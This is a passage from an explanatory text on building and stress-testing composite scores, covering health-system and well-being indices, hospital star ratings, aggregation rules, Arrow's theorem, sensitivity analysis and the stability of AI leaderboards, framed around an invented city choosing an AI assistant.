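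Some of the results also seemed implausible. Williams was surprised that Denmark, where everyone has health care, ranked below the United States on responsiveness. Vicente Navarro contrasted the high ranks of Spain and Italy with their citizens' poor opinion of their health systems. Murray and his colleagues answered that such critics had overlooked efficiency, since the WHO also measured countries' achievements relative to the resources they used. Efficiency could explain a surprising overall rank, but it is a less convincing explanation for the responsiveness ranks, which the WHO did not adjust for spending.

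Murray later co-wrote *World health system performance revisited* (Lauer, Lovell and colleagues, 2004), which used mathematical programming to explore what happens when the relative importance of the five goals varies. Weights that differ between countries would answer Williams's objection about values, but they would make it harder to say what a country's rank means.

### Oxfam's Humankind Index

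The charity Oxfam took its weights from the public. In 2011 it used focus groups, workshops, street stalls, an online survey and an opinion poll to ask people across Scotland what they needed to live well in their communities (Green 2012, *How can we measure Scotland's well-being?*). Oxfam Scotland says that almost 3,000 people took part and that it made a particular effort to reach groups that policy-makers seldom hear from. *Measuring wellbeing in Scotland* (Dunlop and Swales 2012) gives the number of participants as 1,500.

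Katherine Trebeck of Oxfam argued for this approach in *Is Wellbeing collective or individual?* (Green, 2012). She said that the index should reflect the priorities of the people of Scotland, not those of experts or "arbitrary weightings", and that participants had time to deliberate. The claim about time was probably true of the workshops, but much less so of the street stalls and the poll.

The New Economics Foundation, a think tank, turned the answers into 18 factors with weights that add up to roughly 100. Housing and health got 11 each, a pleasant neighbourhood 9, and satisfying work and good relationships 7 each. Having enough money got 6 and a secure source of money 5. Dunlop and Swales don't explain how the answers became weights. Thorpe writes in *Updating the Scottish Humankind Index* (2019) that housing and health ranked first because people mentioned them most often, which suggests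 the weights partly reflect how many people raised each subject.

The Fraser of Allander Institute, a research centre in Glasgow, then matched each factor with an official statistic, multiplied each statistic by the factor's weight and added up the results. The index rose 1.2 per cent during a recession, from 5,428 in 2007–08 to 5,492 in 2009–10. Green explains that people had given more weight to matters such as health than to money, and that reported health and community spirit had improved while the economic measures got worse.

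The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on trade-off rates that nobody in the consultation had discussed. The share of people reporting good health rose from 88 to 93 per cent, which added 53 points to the index. The measure of financial security, based on the change in the risk of unemployment, fell from −3.9 to −10.2, which subtracted 31 points. The participants had said that health was more important than a secure source of money, but not that five more people in a hundred reporting good health would more than make up for a rise in the risk of losing one's job.

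The choice of statistics also changed how much each factor counted. Health and housing had equal weights, but health made up 18 per cent of the total score and housing 11. One reason is that the health measure counted everyone who reported "good" or "very good" health, while the housing measure counted only people who were "very satisfied" with their homes. Other factors had no influence on the change in the index. The institute had no data on relationships, for example, so it used a figure based on working hours, which was 13.2 in both years. Together with housing, which barely changed, these factors had nearly 30 per cent of the weight but contributed almost nothing to the result that made the news.

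In Oxfam Scotland's second set of Humankind Index results, published in 2013, the index had risen by another 1.2 per cent, but most of the changes were not statistically significant, and the charity advised readers to treat well-being as flat. Later that year it launched an online tool for policy-makers, which Michaelson (2013) presents in *How the Oxfam Humankind Index is making measurement matter*. Users rate whether a policy would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on each factor. The tool is meant to broaden their thinking rather than give a precise verdict, so it relies more on the public's list of factors than on the weights.

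The list has also been the more lasting part of the project. Oxfam Scotland's *National Performance Framework* (2022) describes the Humankind Index as one of the first British attempts to measure prosperity in several dimensions, but by then the charity was working mainly through the Scottish government's own list of national outcomes. A charter from the Happy Planet Index (2024) calls the Humankind Index an early step towards indicators that reflect society's priorities, but recommends three to six indicators rather than 18.

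Peter Thorpe, then an economics student, kept the 2011 weights in his update but had to replace most of the original statistics, because changes to a government survey in 2012 had removed many of them. He measured financial security, for example, by the percentage of households with at least £1,000 in savings. Some of the new measures are better. Thorpe argues this for relationships, where he replaced working hours with the percentage of people who strongly agree that they could turn to friends or relatives nearby for support. But a weight of 5 for a change in the risk of unemployment and a weight of 5 for the share of households with savings imply different trade-offs. If the invented city replaces one of its indicators, it should ask the assembly's members to set the weights again, even if their priorities haven't changed.

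## Deciding whether strengths may offset failures

The invented assistant C has the highest plain average because its leads over B on accuracy and recourse outweigh its 18-point deficit on crisis handling. Compensability is the degree to which a good result on one criterion can offset a bad result on another. It depends largely on the formula that combines the indicators, so a city that averages out of habit has already accepted that an assistant may help people in crisis less often if it does enough other things well.

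### Five rules for combining results

The weighted sum is the first of five rules that a city could use. The other four are below, where I is again a normalised indicator, w is its weight and the weights add up to 1:

weighted geometric mean = I₁^w₁ × I₂^w₂ × … × Iₙ^wₙ

minimum = the lowest of I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ

floor, then average = the weighted sum if the system reaches every floor, otherwise no score

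pairwise support for X over Y = total weight of the indicators on which X beats Y, plus half the weight of any ties

A weighted sum lets strengths fully offset failures at a constant rate. In a geometric mean, losing a point on an indicator lowers the score more when that indicator is already low, and a zero on any indicator makes the whole score zero. Taking the minimum allows no offsetting. A floor allows offsetting only above a chosen level. Pairwise comparison counts only which system wins on each criterion, so a large win on one cannot make up for small losses on two others of the same weight.

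With equal weights and the test results in per cent, the rules give:

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 78.3 | 84.3 | 85.0 | C first |
| Geometric mean | 75.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 | C first |
| Minimum | 50 | 70 | 80 | C first |
| Floor of 95 on crisis handling, then average | excluded | 84.3 | excluded | Only B is left |
| Pairwise comparison | beats C | beats A | beats B | No winner |

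The geometric mean is the usual remedy when strengths offset failures too much. The OECD handbook illustrates it with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean is 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second.

In the city's case, the geometric mean makes things slightly worse, widening C's lead over B from 0.7 to 1.4 points. If C failed 23 in every 100 people in crisis, it would fall behind B on the plain average but still win on the geometric mean. B and C each have one result of 85. B's other results are 70 and 98, and C's are 80 and 90, so C has both the higher total and the smaller gap. Any equal-weight formula that penalises imbalance therefore ranks C above B, however severe the penalty. Such a formula treats B's 70 on recourse as a worse failing than C's 80 on crisis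 handling because 70 is the lower number.

To protect people in crisis, the city needs a rule that treats crisis handling differently from the other criteria. Giving crisis handling 36 per cent of the weight and splitting the rest equally is just enough to put B first. But weights only change the ranking, so the city would still need the floor to rule out every assistant on offer when they all breach the assembly's limit.

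### The pairwise cycle and Arrow's theorem

Giuseppe Munda, an economist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has argued for comparing systems in pairs so that weights express importance rather than trade-off rates. In Munda's method, a criterion's weight is more like a number of votes, which go to whichever system does better on that criterion, regardless of the size of the gap.

With equal weights, each assistant beats one of the others on two of the three criteria and loses to the other on two, so the results form a cycle instead of a ranking. Munda's method resolves cycles by scoring every possible ranking and choosing the one with the highest total. The order B, A, C scores 5/3, which is the sum of the support for B over A (2/3), A over C (2/3) and B over C (1/3). Here the orders A, C, B and C, B, A also score 5/3, so the three rankings tie and the method can't choose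 between them.

The assembly's average weights of 30 for accuracy, 20 for recourse and 50 for crisis handling do break it. B beats A by 70 to 30, A beats C by 80 to 20, and B and C tie at 50 each. The order B, A, C scores 2.0, and no other order scores more than 1.6. C comes last, although it narrowly beat A in the weighted sum with the same weights. This method suits an assembly that has only said how important each criterion is, since no one has to set goalposts or trade-off rates. Its drawback is that an assistant directing 98.1 per cent of people in crisis to help would beat B, which directs 98 per cent, as decisively on crisis handling as B beats C, which directs 80 per cent.

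People often explain cycles like this one with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that take several voters' rankings of at least three options and produce a single ranking for the group. Arrow proved that if there are at least two voters and the rule has to work for every possible combination of their rankings, it can't meet all of these conditions:

- The result is always a consistent ranking, without cycles.
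- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem applies to the city if the criteria are treated as the voters and the rule uses only how the assistants rank on each criterion. Simple pairwise comparison breaks the first condition. Munda's method keeps the first condition but breaks the third, since adding another assistant can change the order of two existing ones. The theorem implies that any other rule based only on rankings also breaks at least one condition.

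A composite score need not be arbitrary. A weighted sum with fixed goalposts uses the size of each difference as well as the order. It always gives a ranking (possibly with ties), and adding the weak assistant D does not change the order of B and C. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the sizes on each criterion separately isn't enough to escape the theorem. The sizes also have to be comparable between criteria. The city can therefore have a consistent ranking that irrelevant competitors don't affect only if the assembly or an official decides how many points of accuracy a point of crisis handling is worth.

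The fourth condition also matters less for criteria than for people. A voter who always gets their way is a dictator, but a city could reasonably let crisis handling decide the ranking and use accuracy and recourse only to break ties, which would give the order B, A, C. The problem with this rule is that even a tiny advantage in crisis handling would outweigh any difference in accuracy.

### "Required" points that offset one another

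A formula can allow compensation even when its documentation calls the criteria required. Weval, the testing platform that grades answers against lists of points, says that by default a response "must satisfy all of them to be considered fully successful". But a response that misses one usually just gets a lower score. The documentation in the project's weval-org/configs repository gives this calculation for each prompt:

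1. Separate the required points from the alternative paths. A path is a set of points that together describe one acceptable way to answer.
2. Calculate a weighted average of the grades for the required points, and another for each path. Every point has a weight of 1 unless the test's author changes it.
3. Keep the path with the highest average and ignore the others.
4. If there are both required points and paths, average the required score with the best path's score.

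In Weval's example, the required points average 0.75. One path has grades of 0.2 and 0, and the other has two zeros. The best path therefore scores 0.1, and the final score is 42.5 per cent.

The formula would also give 50 per cent to a response that failed every required point but fully satisfied one of the paths. Strengths can also offset a single failure in simpler tests. Weval's example about taxes has three points: the model should ask a clarifying question before giving suggestions, write between 30 and 500 words, and avoid saying that it is "not a financial advisor" or "not a tax advisor". A model that never asks a question can still score 67 per cent by staying within the word limits and leaving out the disclaimer.

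Weval lets authors give critical criteria more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a test has ten criteria, and the author gives the critical one a weight of 3 and leaves the others at 1. A response that misses only the critical criterion scores 9/12, or 75 per cent, instead of the 90 per cent it would score with equal weights. Each minor criterion the author adds reduces the critical one's share of the score.

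Averaging is reasonable if the aim is to measure general quality, because an answer that makes four of five useful points is better than one that makes none. A buyer can also check the grade for each point and apply a minimum separately. But a score of 75 per cent is not evidence that the answers did what was required.

Other tools can let one failure override high scores elsewhere. An evaluation tool from Drupal, an open-source project best known for website software, lets users who write tests mark a grader as "must pass". Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 0 average 3.75, above the default pass mark of 3.5, but the response fails if the grader that gave the 0 is must-pass. A must-pass grader that doesn't apply to a question can't cause a failure, which would suit the city's recourse criterion, since many conversations involve no decision to challenge. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, for a toolkit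 used in AI training, describes both a weighted sum and a "gate" that sets the reward to zero when a result is below a threshold.

### The Human Development Index and the price of a year of life

Until 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculated the Human Development Index as a plain average of its normalised results for health, education and income, so a high income could fully make up for short lives. Critics had objected for years, and the UNDP then switched to a geometric mean so that doing badly in one area would lower a country's score more.

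Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income per person would raise a country's index under the new formula by as much as one more year of life expectancy. This implied value of an extra year of life was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe and nearly $9,000 in the richest countries. A poor country's index could therefore rise with only a little economic growth, even if its health system was collapsing. Ravallion also thought the implied value of extra schooling was unreasonably high.

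These figures follow from the formula and its goalposts, which in 2010 were 20 years for the lowest life expectancy and $163 for the lowest income. Because income enters the index as a logarithm, the value of one more year is:

value of a year = income × ln(income / 163) / (life expectancy − 20)

Zimbabwe had an income of $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47, so an extra year of life there was valued at 176 × 0.077 / 27, or about 50 cents. (Ravallion's figure is slightly higher, probably because of rounding.) The logarithm explains part of the gap in this value between rich and poor countries, because it makes an extra dollar count for more where incomes are low. With a plain average and the same goalposts, a year of life would be worth about 10 per cent of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. The geometric mean cut this to 0.3 per cent of income in Zimbabwe. It responds to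 proportional changes, and Zimbabwe's normalised income was so close to zero, because its income was only just above the lower goalpost, that even a small gain was proportionally very large.

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the new index, replied in 2011 that it measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and was never meant to put a price on life. On their reading, the figures for rich countries are large because extra income adds little to capabilities there, so it takes thousands of dollars to match a year of life. In a poor country, a small sum adds much more to capabilities.

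The reply justifies a lower figure for Zimbabwe, but not one as low as 51 cents. That figure depends heavily on the lower goalpost of $163, which was the lowest income on record, Zimbabwe's own in 2008. With the $100 goalpost that the UNDP adopted later, the same calculation gives about $3.70, seven times as much, although nothing about life in Zimbabwe has changed. These trade-offs matter even if the index is not a price list, because governments use it to judge whether a country is making progress, and it can rise while people die younger. Ravallion pointed out that other formulas also limit compensation without producing such extreme trade-offs.

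The invented city could make the same mistake with the assembly's goalposts, which run from 95 to 100 for crisis handling. If an assistant improves from 95.1 to 95.2, its normalised result doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 and, with equal weights, its geometric mean rises by 26 per cent. An improvement from 98 to 98.1 raises the mean by about 1 per cent. The geometric mean does exclude C, because C's crisis handling counts as zero. But A would also get zero, even with perfect crisis handling, because its 50 per cent on recourse is exactly at the lower goalpost. The assembly never said that 50 per cent on recourse was unacceptable. Officials who want a floor for a particular criterion should state it explicitly.

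### Hospital star ratings in the United States

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare insurance, rates American hospitals from one to five stars. The rating summarises five groups of measures: mortality, safety of care, readmission, patient experience, and timely and effective care. Each of the first four groups has 22 per cent of the weight, and the last has 12 per cent. If a hospital lacks enough data for a group, CMS redistributes that group's weight among the others.

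The weights have been controversial, especially within the groups. *Properties of the Overall Hospital Star Ratings and Consumer Choice* used data from February 2019, when the ratings covered 57 measures in seven groups. Under the original method, a statistical model gave a measure more weight if it correlated strongly with the others in its group. In 2018 Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it was about to drop from five stars to three, and it traced the fall to the safety group. The model had moved most of that group's weight from a broad measure of complications to one covering only hip and knee replacements, although no one had decided that those operations should represent hospital safety. CMS postponed the new ratings, and its contractor at Yale asked for comments on the method in *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019).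 Since 2021 CMS has used simple averages within each group.

That made the weights easier to understand, but good results elsewhere could still offset poor safety. A hospital whose safety score is one standard deviation below average can make up for it by scoring a third of a standard deviation above average on each of mortality, readmission and patient experience. CMS considered raising the weight of safety from 22 to 30 per cent and shrinking the other weights in proportion. The hospital could still offset its safety score under that change, but it would need to score about half a standard deviation above average on each of the same three groups.

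CMS (2025) took a different approach, announcing that hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety could no longer receive five stars. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), the cap applies only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, and it lowered the ratings of 15 hospitals in 2026, or 0.5 per cent of those rated. From 2027, any hospital with equally poor safety results is due to lose one star, unless it already has only one.

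The second rule will affect far more hospitals. Mondaq's *CMS Updates Pay Price Rules and Adds New Quality Steps for 2026* reports that, by the agency's estimates from 2024 data, the cap would have affected 14 of 2,847 hospitals, while the one-star reduction would have affected 459, about one in six. CMS may change the rule again. The introduction to CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026), a fact sheet from July, mentions a proposal to emphasise safety in the star ratings, but the rest of the document does not describe one. McDermott+'s *CY 2027 OPPS/ASC Payment System proposed rule takeaways* (2026) lists no such change either, so the sentence may be left over from the previous year.

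Neither rule is a floor in the sense the invented assembly intended. A hospital can be among the worst quarter for safety and still get four stars, which most patients would take as a recommendation. The line is also relative, so a quarter of hospitals will fall below it even if all of them are very safe, and three quarters will clear it even if all of them are dangerous. The assembly's limit of one failure in twenty avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how other assistants perform.

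Missing data creates another gap. CMS compares each hospital only with others that have enough data for the same number of measure groups (three, four or all five).

| Peer group | Rated hospitals | Hospitals with at least three safety measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three groups of measures | 177 | 34 (19%) |
| Four groups of measures | 749 | 48 (6%) |
| Five groups of measures | 2,277 | 2,277 (100%) |

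About a quarter of rated hospitals (844 of 3,203) can't lose a star for poor safety because they report too few safety measures. Many have too few relevant patients for a reliable figure, and hospitals usually can't choose which measures to report, so this is probably not deliberate avoidance. An AI developer that could decline a test would have more control over which results are reported, so a city should treat a missing crisis result as below the floor until the test has been run.

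Patients also can't tell which hospitals the cap affected. CMS does not mark them on its comparison website or tell the hospitals in their individual reports. To find out, a hospital has to check whether its underlying score falls in the five-star range. A patient deciding where to have surgery would find it more useful to know that a hospital lost its fifth star over safety than to see four stars.

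### Which wordings call for a floor

A recommendation needs a floor if it makes something a condition of using the system, and a weight if it describes something as desirable or more important than something else. Some wordings could mean either, so the editors have to ask which was intended.

| Wording | Rule it calls for |
| --- | --- |
| "The city must not use an assistant that fails more than one in twenty people in crisis" (invented) | A floor of 95 per cent |
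| Medical AI must perform at least as well as current practice (the Australian jury, paraphrased) | A floor that moves when ordinary practice improves |
| "It must never reveal one resident's details to another" (invented) | A floor of zero failures |
| "Accuracy matters more than speed" (invented) | A larger weight for accuracy, and no floor |
| "The assistant must be accurate" (invented) | Unclear: "must" suggests a floor, but there is no level |
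| Authorities should "encourage and consider" open source software (the Australian jury) | At most a small weight |

A floor of zero needs extra care because no test can prove that an assistant will never do something. If testers find no failures in 300 suitable conversations, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The assembly should know this before it writes "never" into a contract, and it may also want the city to monitor the assistant in use.

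The assembly's reasons help when the wording is unclear. Compensation makes most sense when the same people get the benefits and bear the losses. A resident who waits two seconds longer for a more accurate answer may well be better off. But someone in crisis who gets no help gains nothing when another resident gets a correct answer about recycling. If the members object to that trade-off, they want a floor, even if they wrote "should".

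Organisers can also test directly whether members want a minimum standard by asking, "Would you accept an assistant that failed 10 in 100 people in crisis if it answered every other question perfectly?" Members who say no want a minimum standard that other results can't offset. Those who say it depends are willing to trade, and the organisers can ask them how much better the other results must be to offset a given number of failures.

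### What floors cost

A floor can let a small difference on one criterion outweigh large differences on the others. Suppose one assistant scores 94 per cent on crisis handling and 99 per cent on both other criteria, while a second scores 95, 60 and 40. The city must reject the first, which falls below the floor, but may use the second. Helping one more person in every hundred in crisis hardly seems worth that many wrong answers. Adding floors for accuracy and recourse would exclude the second assistant too, but might leave the city with nothing to buy.

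Measurement error matters most when an assistant's true failure rate is close to the limit. Suppose the testers run 200 crisis conversations and allow at most 10 failures. An assistant with a true failure rate of 4 per cent, which the assembly would accept, has an 18 per cent chance of failing the test. One with a true rate of 6 per cent has a 34 per cent chance of passing. B's score of 98 per cent would be fairly convincing after 200 conversations, because an assistant that really failed one in twenty would do that well less than 3 per cent of the time. After 50 conversations with one failure, B would have the same score, but an assistant that failed one in twenty would do that well 28 per cent of the time.

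More conversations reduce this kind of error, but they don't correct for a judge model that grades too harshly or too generously. The assembly can also say which mistake is worse. If it worries more about using a dangerous assistant than about rejecting a good one, the city should require strong evidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, not just a test result below it. Developers would then have a reason to pay for longer tests.

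Each additional floor makes it more likely that no system will pass. If 80 per cent of systems meet each floor, and meeting one does not change the chance of meeting another, only 11 per cent will meet ten. An editor who turns every "must" in a long list of recommendations into a floor may exclude the whole market, and officials will be tempted to drop whichever floors are inconvenient.

Sometimes rejecting every assistant is the right answer. If B's maker withdraws, the invented city has no assistant it may use, and its residents can keep telephoning the council. The assembly might accept a compromise, such as using A for a trial period while a trained staff member watches for people in crisis. But the members should decide on such exceptions before the tests, when they don't yet know which company would benefit.

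## Testing how much the result depends on these choices

Several of the city's choices were enough to change which assistant came first. An uncertainty analysis measures how much scores or ranks vary when such choices change, and a sensitivity analysis finds which choices cause the variation. Another meeting about the weights would be unnecessary if the ranking hardly changes, but if it changes a lot, the organisers need to know whether to reconsider the weights, the scale or something else.

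### Drawing combinations at random

The simplest test changes one choice at a time, but it misses effects that appear only when two choices change together. The OECD handbook therefore varies everything at once:

1. List the defensible options at every step, such as three scales, three sets of weights and two rules for combining results.
2. Decide how likely each option is to come up. The handbook mostly makes them equally likely.
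3. Draw one option from each list at random, leaving out combinations that don't work. For example, a geometric mean can't use z-scores, because below-average results are negative.
4. Calculate the scores and ranks.
5. Repeat this many times, and report each system's median rank and the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of its ranks.

The handbook tries this on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators that 20 experts had weighted. Each draw picked a scale, a rule for combining results, a weighting method and an expert, and could leave out one indicator. On average, the 23 countries ended up almost three places from their published ranks. The highest-ranked countries stayed ahead of the lowest-ranked, but countries in the middle moved a lot. South Korea, for instance, ranks 5th with an equally weighted sum and 16th with an equally weighted geometric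 mean.

The result depends heavily on the list of options. An analyst can make any ranking look unreliable by including far-fetched options, or solid by including only near-identical ones. It is best to publish the list before anyone sees the test results. When a score is based on deliberation, options that contradict the recommendations don't belong on the list. The invented city, for example, can't treat the limit on crisis failures as optional, and only B meets it. The calculations below leave out the limit only to show how the method works.

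### First-order and total effects

Sensitivity analysis divides the variation among the choices. The handbook uses two measures, which are easiest to interpret if the analyst draws each choice independently of the others:

first-order index of choice i = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

total index of choice i = E(V(Y | X₋ᵢ)) / V(Y)

Y is the result of interest, such as an assistant's rank. Xᵢ is the option drawn for choice i, and X₋ᵢ stands for the options drawn for all the other choices. E is the average, V is the variance, and the vertical bar means "given".

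A choice's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the city settled that choice. It is the same statistic as the main effect in the section on weights, applied to a choice instead of an indicator. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the city settled every other choice. It is higher than the first-order index if the choice interacts with others.

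Suppose the city hesitates between two scales and two sets of weights. The table shows which of B and C scores higher.

| Weights | Scale from 0 to 100 | Min-max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | C | B |
| The assembly's average (30, 20, 50) | B | B |

Let Y be 1 if B wins and 0 if C wins. The average of Y is 0.75 and its variance is 0.1875. With equal weights, Y averages 0.5 over the two scales, and with the assembly's weights it averages 1. The variance of those two averages is 0.0625, so the first-order index of the weights is 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one third. The index for the scale is also one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction, since the scale changes the winner only if the weights are equal. Each choice therefore has a total index of two thirds.

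The city should start with the choice that has the highest first-order index, because settling it removes the most variance. It can ignore a choice only if the total index is close to zero. The figures for the technology index show why it is risky to look at the first-order index alone:

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule for combining results | 0.245 | 0.425 |
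| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Which expert's weights | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The weighting method seems to matter little by itself, but its total index is more than eight times its first-order index. When the OECD fixed the rule as a weighted sum and repeated the analysis, the weighting method had the highest total index, at 0.623. Normalisation hardly mattered in either analysis. It matters more in the city's case, probably because B and C are so close that a small change can reverse their order.

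### The three assistants under every possible set of weights

Suppose the city knows nothing about the right weights and treats every set that adds up to 1 as equally likely. On the scale from 0 to 100, C then comes first in 50 per cent of cases, B in 37 per cent and A in 13 per cent. The same calculation gives very different percentages under other assumptions, so the 50 per cent should not be read as the chance that C is the best assistant.

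| Scale and weights (invented example) | A first | B first | C first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 100, any weights | 13% | 37% | 50% |
| Min-max, any weights | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| 0 to 100, crisis handling weighted most and recourse least | 2% | 98% | under 1% |

The percentages show the share of possible sets of weights under which each assistant scores best. They would be probabilities of being best only if one set were correct and all sets were equally likely to be that one, but the first row includes weights that nobody in the assembly would defend, such as 90 per cent for recourse. The last row keeps only the sets that rank the criteria in the same order as the assembly's average weights, and B wins under almost all of them. Even that row overstates the agreement within the assembly, because the forty members in the smaller camp put crisis handling last.

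The percentages are also calculated as if the test results were exact. With equal weights, raising B's recourse result from 70 to just over 72 puts B ahead of C. If the testers measured recourse in 200 conversations, the 95 per cent margin of error on B's 70 is more than 6 points. They would need about 2,000 conversations to reduce it to 2 points. With the assembly's average weights, B's recourse result would have to be more than 22 points lower for C to catch up. The city can therefore avoid a lot of testing by settling the weights first.

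### University rankings

As president of France, Nicolas Sarkozy wanted French universities to consolidate so that they would climb the Shanghai ranking. *Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011) tested that ranking and its rival from the *Times Higher Education Supplement* by modelling each in many ways. It found that the rankings are sensitive to the set of indicators and to choices such as the weights and the rule for combining results.

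*Higher Education Rankings* (Saisana and D'Hombres, 2008), an earlier report by two of the three researchers, shows how large the effect can be. They took 88 universities that ranked in both the Shanghai top 100 and the British top 200, pooled the twelve indicators of the two rankings, and recalculated the order in 130 scenarios. Harvard was in the top five every time. Washington University in St. Louis had a median rank of 49, but its results were spread over at least ten bands of about five places each, and no band held more than 16 per cent of them. About 50 of the 88 universities had a range too wide for a meaningful rank.

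Saisana and D'Hombres recommend giving each university a range of ranks. This would be less satisfying to read than a league table, but it would stop a government from treating a twenty-place gap as a difference in quality when another reasonable formula would reverse the order. Ranks probably depend even more on the formula further down the list, since these 88 universities were among the best in the world.

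### Where sustainability ratings disagree

Researchers who test a ranking usually have to imagine how other people might have built it. Sustainability ratings offer a more natural experiment, because several agencies rate the same companies on how they treat the environment, their workers and society. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six agencies. They sorted 709 indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

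- Scope: the agencies cover different subjects.
- Measurement: they use different indicators for the same subject. One might check whether a company has a code of conduct, while another counts incidents.
- Weight: they disagree about how much each subject should count.

Berg and colleagues attribute 56 per cent of the disagreement to measurement, 38 per cent to scope and 6 per cent to weight. They also found that an agency's overall view of a company influences the marks it gives in specific categories. A judge model that grades several criteria together may show the same effect.

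An assembly can settle most questions of scope through its recommendations. But if its members then spend a day on the weights and leave the testers to decide what counts as explaining recourse, they may be working on the smaller problem. The split is an average, though, and varies between pairs of agencies. Scope accounts for 81 per cent of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, for example. The split also describes agencies that collect different data, whereas the invented city has one set of test results, so a disagreement about weights can still decide the winner.

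### How stable AI leaderboards are

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) provides the closest real parallel to the city's random weights. It applied 10,000 random sets of weights to a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks for 4,576 AI models. The usual leader lost first place in 38 per cent of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Even with weights close to equal, the leader lost first place in 12 per cent. Removing one benchmark dropped the leader to fourth, even though another benchmark ranks the models in almost the same order as the removed one. Yet nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. A buyer could therefore rely on this leaderboard to make a shortlist, but not to identify the single best model.

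The choice of tasks has a similar effect. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares algorithms that learn to control machines or simulated bodies. When 10 of its 57 datasets were selected at random, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first 24.7 per cent of the time. With 20 datasets, this fell to 15.5 per cent. Using more datasets therefore helps, but anyone who can choose among small sets can probably find one that favours their product.

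The mix of questions can also change the rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built many 1,000-question tests with different mixes of subjects and found significant shifts in rank in about 53 per cent of its comparisons in English. Many of these shifts may be small, because repeated simulations can detect minor differences. Another useful check is to group benchmarks deliberately rather than at random. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines benchmarks into one scale of capability, separates those that AI companies optimise for from the rest.

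Test format can change how models rank, even when the questions stay the same. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable set-ups. The set-ups varied the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, and whether the tester read the model's written answer or calculated which option the model gave the highest probability. One model's score ranged from 31 to 89 per cent. Four models came first at least once, but two of them won 24 of the 26 set-ups between them. The other two won once each, by one question and by three.

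*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared only three models, as the city does. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible rankings occurred under some combination of settings. The models were small and each test had about 300 questions, so larger differences between products might well persist under different settings.

The wording of a judge model's instructions can matter more for a floor than for a ranking. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the same instructions for deciding whether an answer is harmful. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, although the answers stayed the same. It ranked as the least safe of six models under all twelve versions, and most of the changes in order were in the middle of the ranking. But a buyer with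 a limit of 25 per cent would have accepted it under six versions and rejected it under the other six.

Judge models can also give different verdicts when the same comparison is repeated. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with identical instructions. The outcome changed on 21.2 per cent of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because most of the changes cancelled out. That was still enough to affect rankings on a crowded leaderboard, where three identical runs put the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

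Other judge models are more consistent. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four and found that between 0.13 and 9.7 per cent of verdicts changed between runs, depending on the judge. Each judge's results were used to rank ten models, and between two and seven of the nine adjacent pairs in each ranking were too close to separate. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly consistent judge would have had the same problem.

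Changing the judge also affected the results. Ayyagari listed 15 comparisons in which one model should be better, for example because it is a newer version. Twelve came out as expected in every run with the main judge, but only eight did with every judge that graded them.

The averaging rule sometimes makes almost no difference. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how AI models handle long texts, ranked 26 models using arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means in turn, and no model moved more than three places. South Korea's fall from 5th to 16th in the technology index was much larger, probably because countries' results in that index are less balanced.

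Besides changing the current ranking, the choice of rule can affect how easily a developer can manipulate a leaderboard. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of 24 tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top. The median was 13 tasks with the plain average and 22 with the mean win rate, which is the average share of rivals that a model beats on each task. The mean win rate is harder to manipulate, but it ignores the size of each win.

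Some leaderboards pass these tests. *FinTrace* (2026) scores AI systems on financial tasks with nine measures, and its ranking barely changed when its designers reweighted the measures or replaced the mean with the median. In *MiroEval* (2026), six AI research assistants kept the same order when a second judge model scored them, though their scores shifted a lot. Benchmark designers benefit from such results and choose which alternatives to try, but the results fit the general pattern that large gaps survive reasonable changes and small ones often don't.

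### What recalculation cannot reveal

These methods vary only the choices that someone thought to list. Suppose assistant B works well in English but badly in the other languages that residents speak, and nobody tested for this. The city could draw any number of sets of weights for accuracy, recourse and crisis handling without discovering the problem. A stable ranking might even make matters worse, because officials would trust it more.

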